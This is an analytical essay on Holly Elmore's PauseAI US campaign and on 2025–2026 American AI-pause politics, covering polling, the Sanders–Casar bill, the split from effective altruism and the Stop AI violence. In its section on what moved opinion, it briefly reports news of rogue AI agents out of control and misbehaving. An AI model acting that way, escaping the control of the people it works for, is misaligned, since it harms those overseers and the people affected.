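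Many powerful people besides the volunteers opposed the clause. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had signed a letter against it. Seventeen Republican governors and hundreds of state legislators also objected, and child-safety groups campaigned against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the clause's main champion in the Senate, then abandoned it and proposed removing the clause altogether. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, worked with her.

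The lopsided vote makes it harder to work out what the calls did. Even Cruz voted to remove the clause, so the outcome was settled before the roll call. Because 99 senators voted the same way, a researcher would learn almost nothing by comparing those who received many calls with those who received few. Five hundred calls also come to only five per senator, if callers spread them evenly. The Senate's parliamentarian had allowed a revised version of the clause to stay in the bill under the Byrd Rule, and senators removed it by an ordinary amendment.

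PauseAI reported the same campaign to its supporters, writing that "PauseAI volunteers and others" had contacted senators. Adding up the two groups' achievements may therefore count some calls twice.

A few dozen calls about an obscure clause might still catch the attention of an undecided senator. But the attorneys general, the governors and Blackburn could plausibly have won without them, and the vote alone can't show that the calls were needed. An aide's account of when and why a senator changed position would be much better evidence. The organiser who spent weeks pursuing his representative's office has a stronger claim to credit, because he saw that office change its position while he was working on it.

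De Simone ran workshops to help people write to California legislators about SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The legislature passed the bill, so Governor Newsom's 2024 veto doesn't show that the letters failed.

### The break with effective altruism

Elmore's campaign led to her break with effective altruism (EA), the community she came from. In June 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread she had begun in 2022, she wrote that EA had "a serious courage problem" and was afraid of losing its standing with AI companies. About six months later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote on the EA Forum that she no longer considered herself a member of EA. She said, without giving evidence in the post, that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had lied to her in 2023 about why it would not explore a pause, because it served Anthropic's interests. She expected EA to split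 into supporters and opponents of the AI industry.

Many replies came from people who already supported a pause, or were open to one, and resented being told that they wanted to work at an AI lab. One of them had worked with De Simone to argue that grassroots contact with Congress is worthwhile. When this person warned that her tone was driving away potential supporters, Elmore answered that PauseAI did not need them. Another reader thought the antagonism was useful because it attracted people who were tired of EA's manners but still cared about its causes. Others thanked her for her courage.

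One reader asked how PauseAI US tracked its wins and costs, and why it so rarely published the figures. Elmore had described such demands as a way for effective altruists to avoid thinking about a pause. That may sometimes be true, but a donor choosing between charities has good reason to ask.

When Elmore later announced that she was leaving the forum for good, a donor who had given $30,000, partly because of her 2023 essay, told her it was a mistake to write off people like them. Another reader cited a survey of forum users in which 39% wanted AI development paused immediately or AGI never built, and only 5% wanted faster development. EA was therefore less hostile than she made out, although the survey is little evidence of the views of EA's funders and leaders, who were her main target. Elmore believed that effective altruists would come to support a pause once it was popular, and that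 arguing with them would not speed this up.

### Stop AI and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Elmore had always ruled out violence, and PauseAI US requires its volunteers to obey the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) for the Fortune report *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which protested at OpenAI's offices.

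In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers informed police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at the company. He had also allegedly assaulted a leader of Stop AI, and he was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent. PauseAI US had organised a protest with Kirchner before Stop AI was founded, but said it had not worked with the group since.

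The expulsion shows that Elmore enforced her rule, but it didn't stop people from confusing the groups. On the EA Forum, a reader blamed PauseAI for a protest that interrupted a talk, then corrected the comment because Stop AI was responsible. Elmore complained that Stop AI had more or less stolen her organisation's name.

The confusion became far more damaging on 10 April 2026, three days before the Capitol Hill demonstration. A 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He then went to the company's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence.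 He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there when someone told him it would.

All three organisations rejected the attack. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI called such violence morally wrong and the opposite of what it stood for. Elmore pointed out that the server belonged to the international group and that the suspect had never held a role in PauseAI US. She was flying to Washington for the demonstration when the attack happened, and reporters were asking her about it when she landed.

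Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thought the groups still bore some responsibility. She told Goldman that Elmore had never advocated violence but had raised the stakes, and cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity cannot survive AI smarter than people. She thought that young, anxious followers who repeatedly hear that extinction is imminent can become radicalised without anyone telling them to hurt somebody.

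Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, argued that people who ask for regulation or a pause are different from people who want to destroy technology by force, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the first group. He thought that ignoring people's concerns could breed resentment, as it had among the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to breaking machines after nobody listened to them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that peaceful organising gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

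Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, but this case isn't enough to establish whether the groups make violence more or less likely. The suspect's messages show that he spent time among people who feared extinction, but not whether PauseAI's server made him more extreme or whether he went there because he was already afraid. PauseAI US has even less connection to him. Its reputation still suffered, although Elmore had predicted in 2023 that one group's conduct would come to reflect less on the others. She told Goldman that her prediction would still come true.

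### PauseAI disowns Elmore's leadership

In early 2026, PauseAI still listed Elmore's organisation, PauseAI US, as part of its network. Around the beginning of September, it published *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, rejecting the American group's leadership. PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with its own commitment to nonviolence and a poor way to win over opponents. It did not accuse anyone at PauseAI US of physical violence.

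Elmore had been publicly criticising people who joined AI companies and some prominent AI safety figures who had not. In one blog post she imagined AI developers on trial after a disaster and compared them to the defendants at Nuremberg. Some readers of PauseAI's statement took this as a call for state violence. Others answered that a criminal trial is the normal alternative to violence.

Even people who welcomed the separation found the reasoning weak, since judging someone's character is not a form of violence. Yudkowsky didn't endorse every argument in the statement either, but he wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change his organisation's name. Elmore's defenders thought her harshness made it easier for others to criticise AI researchers openly, which is another appeal to the flank effect. A sceptical reader asked whether anyone had made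 a convincing case that it works, and thought that harsh moral condemnation had not been very effective in the animal movement.

PauseAI US was still raising money in October 2026, under the name it shares with PauseAI. Another reader had expected donors to leave after the split and thought the organisation might close.

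## Did public opinion and politics move as she expected?

PauseAI US lost allies in 2026, but by then most Americans agreed with it that AI was moving too fast. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, while about a quarter were happy with the pace. Roughly eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

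Fear of extinction is common too. In September, Quinnipiac University asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were either very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The wording makes it easy to express concern, because someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly be "somewhat concerned". More respondents worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing it on their own (33%). Elmore had said that a pause would deal with both, but rules against misuse might satisfy many of those who worried about people using AI.

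Surveys by different pollsters show the same general pattern. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in all five. He excluded polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be very inaccurate. YouGov, whose polls Elmore cited in 2023, uses such a panel, so its trends are more reliable than its exact percentages.

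### Support for a pause

Support for a pause depends heavily on the other options a pollster offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have said yes to both. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82% agreed that a company should have to demonstrate control over any AI smarter than people before building it. Both organisations favour tighter control of AI, and people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them.

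When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Quinnipiac's "stop" option is milder than Elmore's pause, since evaluating a system's safety might take only a few months, and development could then resume even if the evaluation went badly.

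In 2023, Elmore could cite polls in which majorities supported a pause, but those polls offered no middle option. Three years later, it is well established that a majority wants AI development to slow down, but a majority supports a halt only when slowing down isn't one of the choices. People who want to slow down could still support licensing or mandatory testing, but they are less likely to support an indefinite halt once a politician offers a milder policy.

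### How much do voters care?

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll that comes close to the test of salience one of Elmore's readers had proposed. The Argument, a political magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and about 2% thought it likely and included AI.

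The title is a little unfair, because people can care about an issue without ranking it first or second. The poll also came before a summer and autumn of alarming news about AI. But in late November, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, was still making the same complaint. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) wrote that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already wanted AI developed more carefully, and that the remaining obstacle was that "it isn't yet extremely important to them". He thought the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if voters made it one of the country's top two or three priorities. His list did not include China, whose agreement Elmore's global pause would need.

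Some people who are afraid of AI also doubt that they can do anything about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He talked about the film *Terminator* when Associated Press reporters asked him about AI, but his main worry was losing his job to a self-driving truck. Grassroots lobbying is supposed to change this attitude. Wiblin now tells his readers to write to, call and visit their representatives, the work Elmore accused effective altruists of neglecting in 2023.

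### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. An Associated Press story, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), sets out its main terms:

- It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
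- It would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules.
- After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.
- Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

The bill is close to what Elmore asked for. It is stricter on superintelligence, which it bans permanently, even if building it becomes safe. But its pause on other advanced systems is looser, because it ends once the rules exist, whether or not anyone has solved the problem of controlling those systems. A lenient department could write weak rules quickly and end the pause. The bill would also bind only the United States.

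The bill was unlikely to pass from the start because Republicans controlled Congress and lawmakers had struggled to agree on much smaller AI regulations. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Other politicians moved in the same direction that month. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, running for the Senate in Michigan, went further and backed a pause, as the title of Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) indicates. Many issues affect a Senate race, and few voters rank AI near the top, so the result in Michigan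 can't show whether voters support a pause. But his endorsement does show that a serious candidate thought it was safe to support an idea that, in early 2023, had been the proposal of an open letter.

Elmore had predicted that asking for a pause would make lesser measures easier to pass, and several did appear around the same time. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, signed an executive order on 18 September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. The day before Sanders and Casar released their bill, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. These measures may not have resulted from the flank effect Elmore predicted. Newsom signed his order only two days after Sanders had announced that a bill was coming, which left hardly any time to draft it in response. Both governors were also possible presidential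 candidates in 2028 and could have been responding to polls. If demands for a pause helped, they did so over years, along with everything else that was worrying voters.

### Trump and the industry's money

President Trump resisted both a slowdown and calls for more oversight, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Most voters seem unwilling to trade safety for a lead in AI. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% in the Quinnipiac poll said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% said the opposite. AP-NORC found that slightly under half of adults gave high importance to competing with China. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, but he could ignore public opinion on the issue as long as few people based their votes on it.

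The AI industry was meanwhile spending to keep elected officials on its side. In August 2025, a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The network promised to support candidates who shared its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who didn't. Such spending is most useful on issues that voters don't follow closely, because candidates then have more to fear from hostile advertisements than from disappointed constituents.

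### Did pressure silence the insiders?

Elmore's critics feared that loud campaigning would hurt people working inside AI companies, but by 2026 insiders were speaking more openly than most people in that debate had imagined.

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing development means controlling its speed, a smaller demand than stopping it for as long as safety takes. Some employees went further and endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill under their own names. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path.

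The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also changed their tone, and by the autumn all three were calling for more government oversight than Trump wanted. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

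Under their proposal, development would continue, AI could pass human ability in stages, and the companies would set their own limits, so it falls far short of an indefinite pause. It looks more like the "moving bright line" that Elmore had mentioned as an answer to hardware overhang. But it would require a developer to show that it was ready before going further, and she had called shifting the burden of proof this way her broad goal. Brockman also funds Leading the Future, so a good test of his sincerity will be whether that group attacks candidates who try to write such limits into law.

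The fear that campaigning would silence insiders looks wrong so far, though that doesn't prove outside pressure emboldened anyone. Employees had many reasons of their own to worry, and nobody knows how many kept quiet. The worst setbacks to insiders' efforts had other causes. Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had included transparency requirements for developers, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act.

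### The parties

AI became more partisan, as Elmore had feared, but liberals grew more worried, whereas her example had been Trump taking up the pause. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%.

The gap between the parties seems to have opened mostly during the summer of 2026. In late May, YouGov (2026) found Republicans almost as likely as Democrats to say that AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) found Democrats nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks very serious.

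| View | Poll, all 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% |
| The most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June | 88% | 83% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, in Roser, 22–28 June | 56% | 49% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in Labow, 24–28 September | 76% | 54% |

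Some of the difference comes from the questions, because asking whether a risk is "very serious" picks out people with strong feelings. But the two questions about speed are nearly identical, and the gap between the responses to them grew from 5 points to 22. Different pollsters using different kinds of panel could explain part of that growth, but probably not all of it.

Politicians are further apart on AI than their voters. More than half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, yet neither sponsor of the superintelligence ban was a Republican, and Van Hollen and El-Sayed are both Democrats. There are exceptions on the right. Josh Hawley backed a bipartisan bill on evaluating AI risks, nearly every Republican senator voted in 2025 to preserve state AI laws, and Steve Bannon attended a conference on AI with Sanders in September. The public does not yet clearly favor either party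 on the issue. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while those who preferred one party split almost evenly.

De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer in late 2025 that climate change had become polarised in America and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs." Avoiding polarisation is especially important for his group because its main request is a treaty, which needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and no party is likely to have that alone.

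### What moved opinion?

The longest record of American attitudes gives little support to the view that campaigners changed public opinion. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. That increase came after the release of ChatGPT and the pause letter but before Elmore's essay, which she published weeks after Pew's summer 2023 interviews. The share barely changed over the next three years, while PauseAI US was organising, and was 52% again in June 2026.

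Pew's question is about daily life, so it could easily miss a growing fear of extinction. YouGov's figures for liberals suggest that this fear did grow. But we can't tell what caused it by comparing 2023 with 2026, and several things happened at once in 2026. Quinnipiac presented its September results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and company leaders were asking for a slowdown that same month. The warnings and the calls for a slowdown are linked, because faster progress produces more capable agents, which can do more damage when they misbehave and frighten the people who build them.

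These look like stronger causes than protests. News of an AI system out of control reaches tens of millions of people, and a warning from someone who works at OpenAI is harder to dismiss than the same warning from a campaigner. Even among campaigns, the Future of Life Institute and the publishers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book could reach far more people than PauseAI US. But the news also has limits. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September, after all those warnings.

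Campaigners may have had more influence on what people wanted done once they were frightened. People who have already heard of a pause can ask for one after an incident. Wiblin expects future incidents to cause sudden rises in concern, and he thinks politicians particularly dread being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. If he is right, the thousands of calls and meetings that PauseAI US counts could matter later, even though they have had no visible effect on the polls. To measure the effect now, researchers would need something like surveys before and after a protest, or an experiment in which a random half of the sample sees a campaign's message.

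Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, published a report on AI in 2025 that Transformer quotes at length. The group's researchers complained that most advocacy had been "insider-focused", and they thought social movements "may be particularly well-suited" to a technology that develops quickly and unpredictably. They based this cautious argument on what movements have done elsewhere, not on measurements of what AI protests have achieved.

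Social Change Lab's work on Insulate Britain is more concrete. Members of that campaign blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked them and they declared their own direct action a failure, but the lab credits them with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which moderate groups won real changes in policy. This is better evidence for the flank effect than Elmore's remarks about PETA, but it comes from a different country and a much easier cause, since few powerful companies stand to lose when people insulate their homes.

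Other people doubt that a mass movement would help at all. The writer Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 that it would muddy the policy debate with unworkable proposals and tie respectable organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety, expected a broad alliance to fill up with passionate people who misunderstood the problem, citing arguments over data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, thinks that many experts underestimate the public, but she takes the fear of polarisation more seriously. She also warns that violence can damage a whole movement. The attack on Altman's home in April 2026 could have had that effect, but a month later 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast.
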